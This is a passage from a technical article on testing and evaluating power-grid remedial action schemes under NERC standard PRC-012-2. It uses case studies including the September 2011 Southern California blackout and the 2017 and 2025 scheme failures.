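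R8 requires every scheme owner to take part in a functional test at least once every six full calendar years, or every twelve for a limited impact scheme. It is the only one of the standard's nine requirements that NERC gives a high violation risk factor. The first interval began when the standard took effect on 1 January 2021, so it ends at the end of 2026 for most existing schemes and at the end of 2032 for limited impact ones.

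Each segment has its own test interval, which restarts only when that segment passes. If the owner of the five-unit plant in the earlier example tests the line-status inputs in 2022 and the trip circuits in 2024, the next tests are due around 2028 and 2030. A correct operation in a real disturbance also counts as a test, but only of the segments that operated. If a line opens in 2026 and the scheme correctly trips Unit 1, the interval restarts for Unit 1's trip circuit but not for the other four. The owner can use its analysis of the event, which R5 already requires, as evidence.

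When a scheme operates in a real event, the breaker actually opens, which is excellent evidence that the equipment involved works. It is weaker evidence that the logic is correct, because one event tests only one combination of inputs. A functional test must cover all the scheme's inputs, but the standard doesn't specify how many combinations to try.

If a segment fails, the owner must report the degraded scheme to the grid's operators in real time and submit a correction plan within six months. Operators may have to limit power flows until the repair. If the scheme passes, the owner keeps the records for auditors but need not send them to the Reliability Coordinator, which approved the scheme and may therefore never learn how thorough the later tests were.

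Some North American regions previously tested schemes every year or two. NERC's drafters chose longer intervals to balance the work of testing against the risk from latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until the scheme has to act. They acknowledged that a longer interval increases this risk, but gave no failure rates or costs to justify six years.

The table shows how the test interval affects the average chance that the equipment is out of action when it must operate. The calculation assumes an illustrative rate of one hidden fault per channel every 100 years on average. It also assumes that only a test can reveal a fault and that the owner tests both channels of a duplicated scheme at the same time.

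| Time between tests | Single channel | Both of two independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 2 years | 1.0% | 0.013% |
| 6 years | 2.9% | 0.11% |
| 12 years | 5.8% | 0.44% |

Testing every six years instead of every year makes the single channel about six times more likely to be out of action, and the duplicated pair about 35 times more likely. The increase is larger for the pair because a hidden fault in one channel can go undetected for longer, which leaves more time for the other channel to fail too. Duplicated schemes therefore still need frequent tests, although they are far more dependable than single ones at any given test interval.

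Continuous self-monitoring weakens the objection to long intervals between tests. At Jim Bridger, each device has an alarm contact that operates if the device loses power or its hardware or firmware fails, so these faults don't stay hidden until the next test. But self-tests cannot detect a wrong setting, so an owner whose scheme depends on many manual settings has good reason to test more often than R8 requires. The Salt River Project, for example, tests its scheme every year.

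### One test, step by step

Suppose the five-unit plant has two identical controllers, A and B, each able to run the whole scheme alone. Technicians want to test A while B protects the grid. They choose a day of low exports, when neither controller needs to be armed, and tell the dispatcher about the test.

1. **Isolate the trip outputs.** The technicians open test switches between controller A and the five generator breakers, so that A can issue a trip command without disconnecting a unit. They then disconnect A's live inputs and check that B still has its own.

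2. **Inject simulated conditions.** A test set supplies A with power readings for the five units and signals that show both lines closed. To simulate full output, it sends 300 MW for each unit. The technicians confirm that A arms. They then change the signals for one line to show open breakers and no current.

3. **Compare the outputs with the logic table.** At full output, A should order two units to trip. The two 1,200 MW cases in the earlier table, which call for different numbers of units, show whether A is reading individual units or only the total. The technicians also try cases in which A should do nothing, such as a line opening at 890 MW, just below the arming level, or full output with both lines closed.

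4. **Measure the throughput time.** A recorder notes when the simulated line signal changes and when A's trip contact closes. At Jim Bridger, Miller and colleagues measured less than 17 milliseconds, against the 20 that the design allowed for this step. The breaker's own opening time needs a separate measurement.

5. **Restore the scheme.** The technicians remove the simulated signals, reconnect the live ones and check that A shows the true state of the grid. They make sure that no trip command is still present before closing the trip switches. In the opposite order, a leftover simulated outage could trip a real generator. Finally, they check every switch position and tell the dispatcher that A is back in service.

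This test stops at the open switches, so technicians must separately verify the circuit from each switch to its breaker, for instance while a unit is already shut down for maintenance.

WECC describes a fuller version, in which staff arm the scheme by hand, carry out the actual line outage that should trigger it, and monitor the response at every site. This is also easier when flows are low. The test need not cut off any customers, because operators can move the targeted customers to another circuit before the scheme opens the breaker that normally supplies them.

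### Errors introduced by testing

Testers work on equipment that can disconnect a power station. WECC warns that routine work such as lifting a wire or opening a test switch can trigger a scheme that runs in the control-room computer. If that wire carries a breaker's position to the scheme, the scheme may treat the missing signal as a line outage.

A technician can also leave a scheme disabled without noticing. Some schemes have a maintenance switch that overrides a breaker's position signal while the breaker is out of service. If the switch stays in the maintenance position when the breaker returns, the scheme keeps using false information about the breaker's position. WECC therefore recommends that the control room or a local alarm panel monitor the switch. It also recommends permanent test switches with short, clear labels, so that technicians don't have to disconnect and reconnect wires.

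If one of the scheme's relays also protects a line, a crew testing the line protection may disturb the scheme without knowing it exists. WECC asks for clear labels on these devices and for procedures that alert the dispatcher before anyone tests or modifies them. Test equipment can also connect the two halves of a duplicated scheme, creating a shared point of failure.

The Salt River scheme has interlocks that help prevent some of these mistakes. Each substation and the Palo Verde nuclear plant has a test switch that disables tripping and notifies dispatchers. Push buttons at Palo Verde send a test trip signal to each substation, but only when the switches at both ends are in the test position, so the full system test needs people at both sites. The annual tests cover the wiring and contacts, each relay's settings and logic, and end-to-end arming and tripping. The interlocks protect customers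 during testing by blocking the trip contacts, so a test run this way does not prove that the breakers open.

### Southern California Edison's centralised scheme

Most schemes have their logic in one or a few substations. *How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)*, by Zhang and Rodriguez, explains that Southern California Edison has moved some of its logic to the control centre. The utility has 12 stand-alone schemes and four centralised ones. In the centralised schemes, substation relays send line status and power flows to controllers at the main and backup control centres, which send trip commands to relays at generators and load sites. The system has two parallel halves, each with three computers, and a tripping relay acts only if at least two of the three agree.

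Putting the logic in one place makes it easier to test. Engineers can simulate disturbances and run automated test procedures without programming each substation separately. Zhang and Rodriguez, who work for the utility, list lower testing labour among the benefits. But every command now depends on a wide-area network, so the network needs testing as thoroughly as the logic.

The network carries the most traffic at the moment the scheme has to act. Under the original message protocol, many relays could start sending and repeating messages at once during a disturbance, and every device received all of them. The utility needed complicated workarounds until it finished moving to a protocol with addressed messages in 2023. A test that simulates one line outage on a quiet network could therefore underestimate the delay in a large disturbance. For a similar reason, the Salt River engineers, who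 first timed their Ethernet network when it carried little other traffic, planned to measure it again after the utility added more devices.

Southern California Edison's schemes can trip some generators and customers outside its territory. In those cases, the utility's relay sends the command over a dedicated circuit to another relay at the customer's site, and an end-to-end test has to include that last link.

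Zhang and Rodriguez explain why automated testing is attractive, but they give no number of test cases, error rate or measured response time, so readers cannot judge how well the scheme performed. The published evidence from Jim Bridger is much more detailed.

### Fault tests on a real-time simulator

How much generation the Jim Bridger scheme trips depends on the type of fault and its distance from the plant. A special relay on each critical line has to classify the fault within about two cycles, or 33 milliseconds. Baskin, Thompson and Lawhead (2009), in *Design and Testing of a System to Classify Faults*, tested this relay on a real-time digital simulator, a computer that solves a model of the grid fast enough to drive real equipment. The simulator feeds voltages and currents to the relay. When the relay sends back a trip signal, a breaker opens in the model and the simulated grid responds.

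The first design failed these tests. It was meant to distinguish balanced three-phase faults from unbalanced two-phase faults by measuring the imbalance between phases. But for just over a cycle after a fault begins, the relay's filters can produce a false reading of imbalance. A dangerous three-phase fault could then look like a milder two-phase fault, and waiting for the reading to settle took too long. The engineers replaced the fixed threshold with one that rises with the fault current. In one example, this allowed a correct decision after half a cycle instead of one and an eighth cycles.

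They then ran an automated series of faults on each line, combining

- five patterns of power flow
- eleven fault locations
- ten fault types
- three points on the voltage wave at which the fault began.

That makes 5 × 11 × 10 × 3 = 1,650 faults per line, and each series took about 14 hours. The table shows the errors on one line and on the line with the worst results.

| Line from Jim Bridger | Two-phase fault classified as three-phase | Distant fault classified as close |
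|---|---|---|
| Threemile Knoll | 1 of 1,650 | 43 of 1,650 |
| Borah | 5 of 1,650 | 94 of 1,650 |

All these errors would make the scheme treat a fault as more severe than it was, so it might trip more generation than necessary, but not less. The designers preferred errors in this direction, and Baskin and colleagues considered the results acceptable.

The overall error rate of 2.6% depends on where the engineers placed the test faults. The relay should treat a fault as close if it is within the first 25% of the line. On the Threemile Knoll line, it made distance errors only at the 30% point, where it misclassified 43 of 150 faults. It made none at 25% or 35%, and the engineers tested no other points in that range. More test points just beyond the 25% boundary would have produced a higher error rate.

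The engineers also ran the series repeatedly with different timer and threshold settings and kept the best compromise. The published counts therefore show how the relay performed on the cases used to tune it. Testing it on new locations and power flows would have been a stronger final check. The engineers also used a reduced grid model because the simulator could handle only a limited number of nodes, but they compared its fault levels with those of the full model.

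### Choosing cases when there are too many

The complete Jim Bridger scheme has far more possible inputs than one relay. Its controllers hold eight tables, each with 64 × 1,000 × 4 = 256,000 entries, apparently for 64 contingencies, 1,000 combinations of existing outages and four seasons. The scheme's test simulator can play several hundred prepared scenarios in a few hours. At 100 an hour, testing each of the 256,000 combinations once would take about 107 days of continuous running. Testing each at ten levels of plant output would take nearly three years. Shah and colleagues ran 130 cases for the upgrade, about one for every 2,000 combinations.

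Engineers therefore have to choose which cases to test. WECC advises identifying the critical scenarios and testing arming, detection, activation and completion under the extreme conditions the scheme is designed for. For fixed logic, the most informative cases are often on either side of a point where the correct response changes, such as 890 and 910 MW at the five-unit plant. Engineers can find these points because the rules are written out. A few cases well inside each range between these points then give reasonable assurance about the rest of the range, unless a programming error affects only an unusual combination of conditions.

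Faulty inputs need their own test cases. At Jim Bridger, testers can skew one power reading to check that the other two controllers outvote it, or make the readings differ between the two controller sets to check the supervisors that resolve disagreements. The replica used for the upgrade had only one set, so testers needed the full installation to test a disagreement between sets.

Real disturbances provide test cases that engineers had not thought to write. The Jim Bridger scheme records its inputs and outputs during each event, and engineers can replay the inputs after changing a setting. The simulator removes the original response and adjusts the later inputs to match the scheme's new response. Old test cases are also worth keeping. For the upgrade, engineers converted the existing test files to the new format so they could check that the wind-farm logic had not broken existing functions.

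Each test case also needs a correct answer to compare with the scheme's output. If the people who write the logic table also write the expected answers, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the scheme will pass. A simple safeguard is to have a second planner work out the answers from the stability studies without looking at the table.

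## When a scheme works as designed and makes a disturbance worse

A remedial action scheme can pass every functional test, follow its logic table exactly in a real disturbance, and still leave the grid worse off. Requirement R5 of PRC-012-2 allows for this. It applies whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected. The owners then have 120 full calendar days, or a period agreed with the Reliability Coordinator, to answer four questions:

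1. Did events or conditions on the grid appropriately trigger the scheme?
2. Did the scheme respond as designed?
3. Was it effective against the problem it was designed to address?
4. Did its operation cause any unintended or adverse response on the grid?

The answers can differ, as the five-unit plant from the earlier examples shows. Suppose a faulty contact reports an open line when both lines are in service, and the scheme trips two units. The trip was unnecessary, but the logic responded as designed to the signal it received. Now suppose a line really opens while a distant line is out for repair, and the scheme trips the two units listed in its old table. The trigger and the response are both correct, but the plant falls out of step, so the scheme is ineffective. In a third case, the plant stays in step, but the generators that replace the lost 600 MW overload a line in another area,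 a problem that only the fourth question reveals.

NERC's glossary defines a misoperation as the failure of a protection system to operate as intended for protection purposes, whether it doesn't trip, trips too slowly or trips unnecessarily. Engineers often use the word more broadly, for any wrong action. NERC's definition suits a relay, which only has to isolate a fault, but not a scheme that does exactly what its designers intended and blacks out a city. PRC-012-2 instead uses "incorrect operation", which includes inadvertent operation and failure to operate. That term doesn't clearly cover a correct operation with harmful results either, but the third and fourth questions do.

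Those last two questions are also the hardest for an owner to answer alone, because they concern the wider grid. The scheme's own records may be enough to answer the first two, but NERC notes that owners may need help from their transmission planner with the others. Owners have to send the analysis to the Reliability Coordinator only if they find a deficiency, so an owner that looks only at its own network could miss harm elsewhere and have nothing to report.

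### Eleven minutes in September 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, an 11-minute disturbance cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California. That was at least five million people, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) for Southern California Edison. In a joint inquiry, FERC and NERC staff reconstructed the sequence from high-speed recordings and simulated what would have happened if the automatic schemes had acted differently.

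San Diego's two main routes for importing power were a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona in the east and Path 44, a group of five 230-kilovolt lines from the Los Angeles area in the north. The smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in south-eastern California, lay between the two routes. A 230-kilovolt line called the S Line linked it to San Diego's system at the Imperial Valley substation.

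Two schemes on these lines matter here:

- The S Line scheme tripped generators in Mexico that fed the Imperial Valley substation if more than 269 MW flowed from there into the district. If the flow exceeded 289 MW, it opened the S Line itself.
- The San Onofre separation scheme, owned by Edison, disconnected all five lines of Path 44 if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes. The higher the current, the sooner it acted.

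The disturbance began when a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment, and the eastern line tripped. About 77% of its flow moved to Path 44 and the rest to the lower-voltage networks in between. Transformers in those networks overloaded and tripped one after another, and each loss pushed more power onto Path 44. The table tracks the current on that path, with most figures from FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) and the rest from the inquiry's more detailed record.

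| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Line from Arizona trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley trip | 6,700 |
| 15:32:10 | Ramon transformer trips | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers and a generator around Yuma trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | District loses its El Centro–Pilot Knob line | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 |
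| 15:38:02 | S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | San Onofre scheme disconnects Path 44 | Path open |

Current on Path 44 had already passed 8,000 amperes when the S Line scheme acted. NERC's *Pacific Southwest Disturbance September 8, 2011* (2012) shows that the separation scheme's timer started at 15:37:55 and ran for 26 seconds. San Diego's supply depended on whether the current fell back below the scheme's setting in that time.

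### Why tripping generation made things worse

Tripping generation relieves a line if it reduces the power that has to flow through it. By 15:37:55, the S Line was the last supply to the southern part of the district's network, so its flow depended mainly on how much power the district's customers were using. Tripping the Mexican generators could do little to reduce that flow. The trip mostly changed where the power came from, and the lost 432 MW now had to arrive over Path 44. At 230 kilovolts, 432 MW is about 1,080 amperes, which is close to the recorded rise of 1,100.

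Four seconds later, the scheme opened the S Line. This removed the district's demand from Path 44 and lowered the current by about 800 amperes, less than the generator trips had added.

The inquiry's simulations showed that if the scheme had opened the S Line and left the generators running, the current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amperes. The district would still have gone dark, but San Diego and Yuma would probably have kept their supply. If the scheme had done nothing, or had tripped only the generators, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes and the separation scheme would still have acted. Path 44 would therefore have exceeded the limit even without the S Line scheme, but tripping the generators cancelled the relief that opening the S Line would have brought.

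A third scheme, near Blythe in the California desert, also operated when the El Centro–Pilot Knob line tripped. It disconnected 128 MW of generation but did not increase the flow on Path 44, because that generator was not on the San Diego side of the path.

### What happened after the separation

The San Onofre scheme left San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area as an electrical island. Together they had about 6,900 MW of demand and were importing about 3,400 MW, so they lost roughly half their supply at once. A large deficit was inevitable whenever the scheme acted, because its trigger of 8,000 amperes at 230 kilovolts corresponds to about 3,186 MW. Comparing that figure with local demand and generation could have revealed the danger without a detailed simulation.

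Underfrequency load shedding then disconnected about 3,800 MW of customers in the island. That would have covered the lost imports if every generator had kept running. But generators totalling about 590 MW tripped in Baja California while load shedding was still under way, and another 570 MW tripped in San Diego soon after. Frequency paused near 57.2 hertz, then dropped below 57, where most of the remaining generators were set to disconnect. The whole island had lost power by 15:38:38.

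The two reactors at San Onofre were still connected to the grid to the north. The sudden separation made their turbines speed up briefly, and the turbine controls shut down both units, which had been producing about 2,300 MW. The shutdown was unplanned, but it helped the rest of the western grid, which had too much generation after just losing 3,400 MW of demand. It reduced the surplus to about 1,100 MW.

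The next table applies R5's four questions to the two schemes, although R5 did not exist in 2011.

| Question | S Line scheme | San Onofre scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriately triggered? | The flow exceeded the setting, but the transformer the scheme protected was not overloaded | The current exceeded the setting, but nobody had studied whether the setting was suitable |
| Responded as designed? | Yes | Yes |
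| Effective? | No; there was no transformer overload to relieve, and the district still collapsed | It ended the overload on Path 44 but did not prevent a collapse |
| Adverse response? | Yes, about 1,100 amperes more on Path 44 | Yes, the blackout of San Diego, Baja California and Yuma |

If an analysis had stopped at the second question, it would have found nothing wrong with either scheme.

### How the owners had studied the schemes

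The S Line scheme was meant to protect a transformer at the district's El Centro substation. When the scheme acted, the transformer was carrying 38% of its normal rating, and its own overload protection was set to trip at 178%. The district had chosen the scheme's settings without studying how they would work with its other protection. San Diego Gas & Electric, which operated the scheme, had checked it only against its own protection.

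The inquiry also questioned whether the grid still needed the scheme. The district had since installed another transformer at El Centro, which addressed one of the original concerns, and changes at a San Diego substation had addressed the other. But WECC had classed the scheme as a local area protection scheme, a class it did not review periodically, so no one was required to check whether the scheme was still needed.

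The district's operations staff had nevertheless foreseen part of the cascade. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) for the Imperial Irrigation District describes the district's plan for 8 September. In it, staff predicted that losing both Coachella Valley transformers would trip the Ramon transformer and load the S Line to 109% of its normal rating. The scheme was set to act at 108%, so they expected it to trip generation at Imperial Valley. As FERC describes it, the prediction did not extend to the effect on Path 44.

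Edison had done no studies of the San Onofre scheme's effects. It had classed the scheme as a safety net, meant for extreme events, and believed this meant studies were not required. WECC's guideline at the time called for review of a safety net if its unintended operation would cause cascading or break performance standards. Without studies, Edison could not know whether its scheme needed review.

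The inquiry ran the missing study and found that if the scheme acted by mistake on an otherwise normal day, voltage could collapse when San Diego's demand was above about 3,500 MW. Demand had exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, about a tenth of the year. The inquiry also found that if the scheme had not acted on 8 September, voltages in San Diego would have been acceptable and the area around San Onofre would have had only minor overloads.

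Operators did not know how close the scheme was to acting. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) for the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, CAISO's operators were "not uniformly aware" of the 8,000-ampere setting and had no alarm for it. They were instead watching Path 44's 2,500 MW operating limit and believed they had 30 minutes to bring the flow back under it.

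San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. Doing so would have reduced the final current by about 600 amperes, from 8,700 to 8,100. Operators would probably still have needed to act earlier or disconnect more customers, which makes the missing alarm more serious.

### Recommendations and replies

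Five of the inquiry's 27 recommendations addressed these schemes and their effects:

- The owners of the S Line scheme should reconsider its design and settings.
- Edison should coordinate the San Onofre scheme with generator controls and underfrequency load shedding.
- Generator owners should check whether their turbine controls are too sensitive to sudden acceleration.
- WECC and the owners should periodically review every scheme, including safety nets and local schemes, and ask whether it is still necessary.
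- CAISO and Edison should promptly check the effects of an unwanted operation at San Onofre, and consider taking the scheme out of service in the meantime.

WECC had already changed its definition of a remedial action scheme on 1 October 2011, about three weeks after the blackout, to include safety nets and local schemes. Edison re-examined all its similar separation schemes, changed the settings on some, and disabled and removed others. It also agreed to study a fifth of its wider set of special protection and overload schemes each year until the end of 2018. The list of separation schemes that remained in service is confidential, so the public record of the settlement doesn't show what Edison did with the one at San Onofre.

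FERC and NERC enforcement staff concluded that Edison had failed to coordinate its scheme with other protection. Edison agreed to a $650,000 penalty, accepting the facts but neither admitting nor denying a violation. The staff also found, among other things, that the irrigation district's planning studies left out control devices and protection systems. The district agreed to a $12 million settlement, with $9 million to go into battery storage, and neither admitted nor denied the inquiry's sequence of events, simulations and findings. CAISO settled for $6 million on similar terms.

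FERC (2015) announced the sixth and last settlement, in which WECC agreed to pay $16 million. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015) describes that case as an investigation of WECC in its role as Reliability Coordinator. Because the companies settled, no hearing tested the inquiry's simulations. The simulations still deserve some confidence because the model closely reproduced the recorded flow on Path 44 before the staff used it to examine alternatives.

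### What the present standard would catch

PRC-012-2 would make it much harder to leave a scheme like the one at San Onofre unstudied. R4 requires an evaluation every five years, and safety nets are no longer exempt. The Planning Coordinator must determine whether the scheme deals with the condition it was designed for and avoids adverse interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. A serious evaluation of the San Onofre scheme would involve simulating the loss of Path 44 at 8,000 amperes, which would make the shortage of power in San Diego obvious.

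The turbine trips would be easier to miss, because the simulation would show them only if the generator models included the acceleration limits in the turbine controls. Similarly, it would show the generator trips during load shedding only if the models included those generators' frequency settings, which belonged to several companies in two countries.

The scheme could also pass the test for unwanted operation if voting kept any single faulty component from triggering it, even though a full unwanted operation could black out San Diego.

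Edison was already subject to a coordination requirement in 2011, and the staff found that it had not complied, so a new rule with the same content might have failed too. The more important change is that a Planning Coordinator must now do the evaluation and send the results to the Reliability Coordinator and affected neighbours. The Planning Coordinator for Edison's area in 2011 was CAISO, and some of CAISO's own operators did not know the setting. The change therefore helps only if the evaluator obtains the details of each scheme.

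The S Line scheme is a more doubtful case. As a former WECC local scheme, it would now have limited impact status. The Planning Coordinator would verify that status by checking the effects of an unwanted operation and of a failure to act. On an ordinary day, the grid might well tolerate the loss of 432 MW and one line, and if the scheme failed to act, the transformer would still have its own protection. The scheme could pass both checks because neither reproduces the conditions of 8 September, when it operated correctly on a grid that was already failing.

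Two other parts of the evaluation are more likely to catch the problem. A planner who asked whether the scheme still dealt with its original problem would probably find that the problem had gone, and could recommend retiring the scheme. The planner would also have to check for adverse interactions, but finding this one would mean simulating the loss of the Arizona line, then the transformer trips through the district's network, and then the action of the S Line scheme. The Arizona line had tripped several times before, most recently in July 2011, without causing a cascade, so its history gave planners little reason to simulate that far.

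The planner would also need a model that included the district's 92-kilovolt lines. These carried about 12% of the Arizona line's flow after it tripped, but WECC and the utilities did not count them as part of the bulk electric system. Models that included the same equipment could still differ. WECC's planning model gave the Coachella Valley transformers twice the impedance that its real-time model did, which changed the transformers' calculated loading by about 16%.

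The S Line scheme's low threshold might also go unreviewed, because an owner who changes only the trigger level of an existing scheme does not need new approval. Owners can therefore easily correct a bad setting or introduce one.

PRC-012-2 would not have given CAISO's operators an alarm, because it doesn't require anyone to display how close the grid is to triggering a scheme. Separate operating standards cover monitoring, and the enforcement staff found that CAISO had violated one of them.

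An R5 analysis of the San Onofre scheme could not have prevented the blackout, because conditions had never reached the scheme's setting before and there was no operation to analyse. After the blackout, 120 days might have been too short for the analysis. The inquiry involved more than 30 senior technical staff and about 500 data requests, and took almost eight months to publish its findings. R5 allows a longer schedule by agreement, but it does not let an owner demand the recordings from neighbouring companies that the fourth question may require.

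## When a scheme fails to act or acts without cause

Both schemes that worsened the 2011 blackout worked as their designers intended. In other disturbances, schemes have failed to act when needed or have acted unexpectedly. The best-documented cases are failures to act, and in the two most serious of these, from 2017 and 2025, no component of the scheme had broken.

### August 2017: a closed switch that appeared open

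NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse*, published in October 2018, describes an event on an unnamed company's grid in the north-eastern region. On 9 August 2017, crews were preparing to replace a disconnect switch on a 500-kilovolt line (Line A in the report). Such a switch isolates a line from its substation once the breakers have opened. The work would take a month, so the crews installed a temporary bypass to keep the line in service.

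An auxiliary relay copies the disconnect switch's position to the line's protection and to the scheme. A technician wanted this relay to show "closed" throughout the work, so that the protection would treat the line as connected. Disconnect switches are usually open during a line outage, so the technician assumed this one was too and toggled the relay to reverse its signal, without checking the switch or the labels on the relay. But the switch was closed, because the crew needed it closed to remove it, so the relay now showed it as open.

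The line returned to service in the early hours of 10 August, and the false signal had two effects:

- It enabled stub bus protection, which guards the short stretch of conductor between the breakers and an open disconnect switch. Almost no current should flow there, so the protection treats a large current as a fault.
- After one second, it disabled the scheme's detection of the loss of Line A. This was a deliberate security feature, presumably meant to stop a line that is already out of service from triggering the scheme later.

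Nothing happened until about midday, when rising generation pushed the flow on Line A above the threshold of the stub bus protection. The protection opened the line's breakers at that substation, although there was no fault. The Reliability Coordinator later confirmed that the scheme was correctly armed to respond by tripping Lines B, C and D, some generation and several large industrial customers. But the scheme did nothing, because it could no longer detect the loss of Line A.

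Line B stayed in service for another 58 seconds, until its overvoltage protection tripped it. The area then had far more generation than demand. Two more lines tripped as power swung back and forth, one tripped when frequency reached about 61.7 hertz, and two tripped above 65 hertz. A large part of the company's grid separated from the rest, and only a small pocket stayed powered, using local generation.

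The single-component test described earlier treats the loss of a line and the failure of the remedial action as two separate faults. Suppose a line trips unexpectedly once a year, and the scheme's detection is off for half a day each year. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about once in 730 years. Here, one wrongly set relay caused both, so they were almost certain to happen together once the flow rose.

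### Why redundancy and testing would have missed it

A second controller or voting would not have helped if every controller took the switch position from the same auxiliary relay. A functional test on 8 August could not have found the error, because it didn't exist yet. A test on the morning of 10 August might also have missed it, because simulated inputs would have replaced the false signal. Technicians would have been more likely to notice the error after reconnecting the live inputs.

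The company normally received no indication when the scheme stopped detecting a contingency. Operators could therefore see that the scheme was armed without knowing that it could not respond to the loss of Line A. NERC suggests an alarm whenever anything other than the operators' own "Master Block" control disables detection of a contingency. The company agreed only to explore such an alarm for critical equipment. It also revised its written procedures, which had not clearly told staff to check a device's position before changing its auxiliary relay.

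An alarm would have given operators several hours to act, but if it also sounded for every planned line outage, they might learn to ignore it. A more selective alarm would compare the switch position with the measured current. If a line carries hundreds of megawatts while its switch appears open, either the line is on a bypass or the switch signal is false, and in both cases the scheme's detection needs attention.

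### November 2025: a scheme disarmed before switching

On 13 November 2025, a disturbance centred on Wyoming and South Dakota cut power to about 250,000 customers. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) traces it to a planned outage. PacifiCorp, which also owns the Jim Bridger scheme, wanted to take the 500-kilovolt line from the Aeolus substation to Clover out of service for work on reactors. That line and a second one, from Aeolus to Anticline, carried much of the region's wind and coal power to distant cities. A remedial action scheme at Aeolus trips wind farms if either line goes out.

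The scheme would also have tripped wind farms when an operator opened the line on purpose, and staff would have had to reset generators by hand at the station. PacifiCorp's operating manual allowed operators to avoid this by raising the arming setpoint above the actual flow, which left the scheme in service but unarmed. Operators were then supposed to simulate the outage without the scheme and reduce wind generation until the simulation showed no problems.

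The procedure was reasonable as long as the simulation was right, because lowering generation in advance would achieve what the scheme was meant to do. That day, the control rooms of PacifiCorp and two Reliability Coordinators, RC West and SPP, each ran its own simulation of the area. RC West and SPP each monitored one side of the boundary between their areas.

| Control room | Scheme in its simulation | Result | Why it missed the danger |
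|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | Disarmed | No violations reported | Low-voltage alarms for the new substations had been off since 2020, and many modelled generators could supply unlimited reactive power |
| RC West | No generation tripped | Low voltages, and some cases with no solution | About 64 unsolved cases in two months had weakened trust in the tool, and no alarm showed that the scheme was disarmed |
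| SPP | Armed | No problems | It could not see whether the scheme was armed, so it assumed that it was |

PacifiCorp's simulation had calculated 450 kilovolts at Aeolus, low enough to count as a violation, but the real voltage fell much further. In the model, 43% of generating units either lacked a curve limiting their reactive power or did not apply it, so they could support voltage beyond the real units' physical capability.

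RC West's display showed the scheme's status as a white box that changed from solid to empty, but nobody telephoned to say that the setpoint had changed. RC West expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind generation before switching, while PacifiCorp understood from an earlier call that no reduction was needed. A delay made matters worse because the day-ahead studies assumed an outage at 8:00, but the switching crew could not reach one substation until noon, when forecast wind generation was over 1,000 MW higher.

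At 12:43:34, the operator opened the line's breaker at Aeolus. Voltage there fell to about 28% of normal in a third of a second, and relays correctly tripped the second 500-kilovolt line. Thirteen lower-voltage lines then tripped. Within 0.63 seconds, part of Wyoming and South Dakota had separated from the western grid, with about 4,500 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of demand. This island collapsed within six seconds. In all, the western grid lost about 4,850 MW of generation.

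SPP's simulation suggests that an armed scheme would have tripped enough wind generation to prevent the collapse, although that result depends on SPP's model. The scheme's logic worked correctly, because the flow was below the raised setpoint. Before the arming procedure was approved, a reviewer could have asked what operators do with the scheme during planned switching and questioned the procedure's reliance on a single simulation.

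PacifiCorp plans to stop relying on manually raised arming limits and to require a separate offline study shortly before switching on critical lines. RC West plans to give certain changes in a scheme's status its highest alarm priority, and to widen the requirements for notifying it when someone arms or disarms a major scheme. SPP wants live data on the Aeolus scheme's thresholds and status.

### The western separation scheme in April 2017

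WECC-1, the scheme for the California–Oregon Intertie, could do the most damage if it operated without cause. The intertie is a group of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California, and the scheme's equipment belongs to utilities in almost every western state and province. WECC-1 can trip north-western generators and Californian pumps, and switch devices that steady voltage and power flow. According to AESO's list of major western schemes, it can also start a separation scheme at Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet, which would split the western grid into northern and southern islands.

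In 2015, WECC simulated underfrequency load shedding in each of the islands that such a split would create, assuming a 25% imbalance between demand and generation. Frequency stabilised above 59.5 hertz in every island, but only just above it in several southern ones.

WECC-1 operated on 14 April 2017. Two of the intertie's 500-kilovolt line sections, Malin–Round Mountain 2 and Round Mountain–Table Mountain 2, were out for scheduled work. At 9:34, protection tripped a third, Round Mountain–Table Mountain 1. According to Henneberg and colleagues, this severely restricted the intertie and pushed the flow on Path 49, which runs west from Arizona, to its operating limit.

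The two paths affect each other because the main western lines form a ring around thinly populated Nevada and western Utah. If the Pacific side is weak, more power from the north-west flows inland and enters California from the east. Tripping generation in the north-west reduces the flow on both routes. WECC-1 tripped 1,300 MW there, about the output of one Palo Verde reactor.

The trigger was therefore a real line loss, and Henneberg and colleagues treat the event as an operation of the scheme, not a misoperation. They report that generation tripped but the grid did not separate. An analyst would need the flows at that moment and the scheme's arming levels to judge whether 1,300 MW was the right amount. No public document appears to describe a later change to the scheme.

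Genuine operations can be even larger. On 16 May 2014, remedial action tripped generation at Grand Coulee and several other north-western plants. WECC found that the total was comparable to the largest loss assumed for the western grid in NERC's frequency standard. Engineers used recordings of the event to check their simulation models, so a scheme's operation can also help test the studies behind its settings.

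### A false operation and a lost communication path

Detailed public accounts of false operations are harder to find. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* summarises one, published in August 2019, in which "an external physical action" unexpectedly triggered a scheme. The scheme disconnected a large amount of generation and many customers, as it was set to do.

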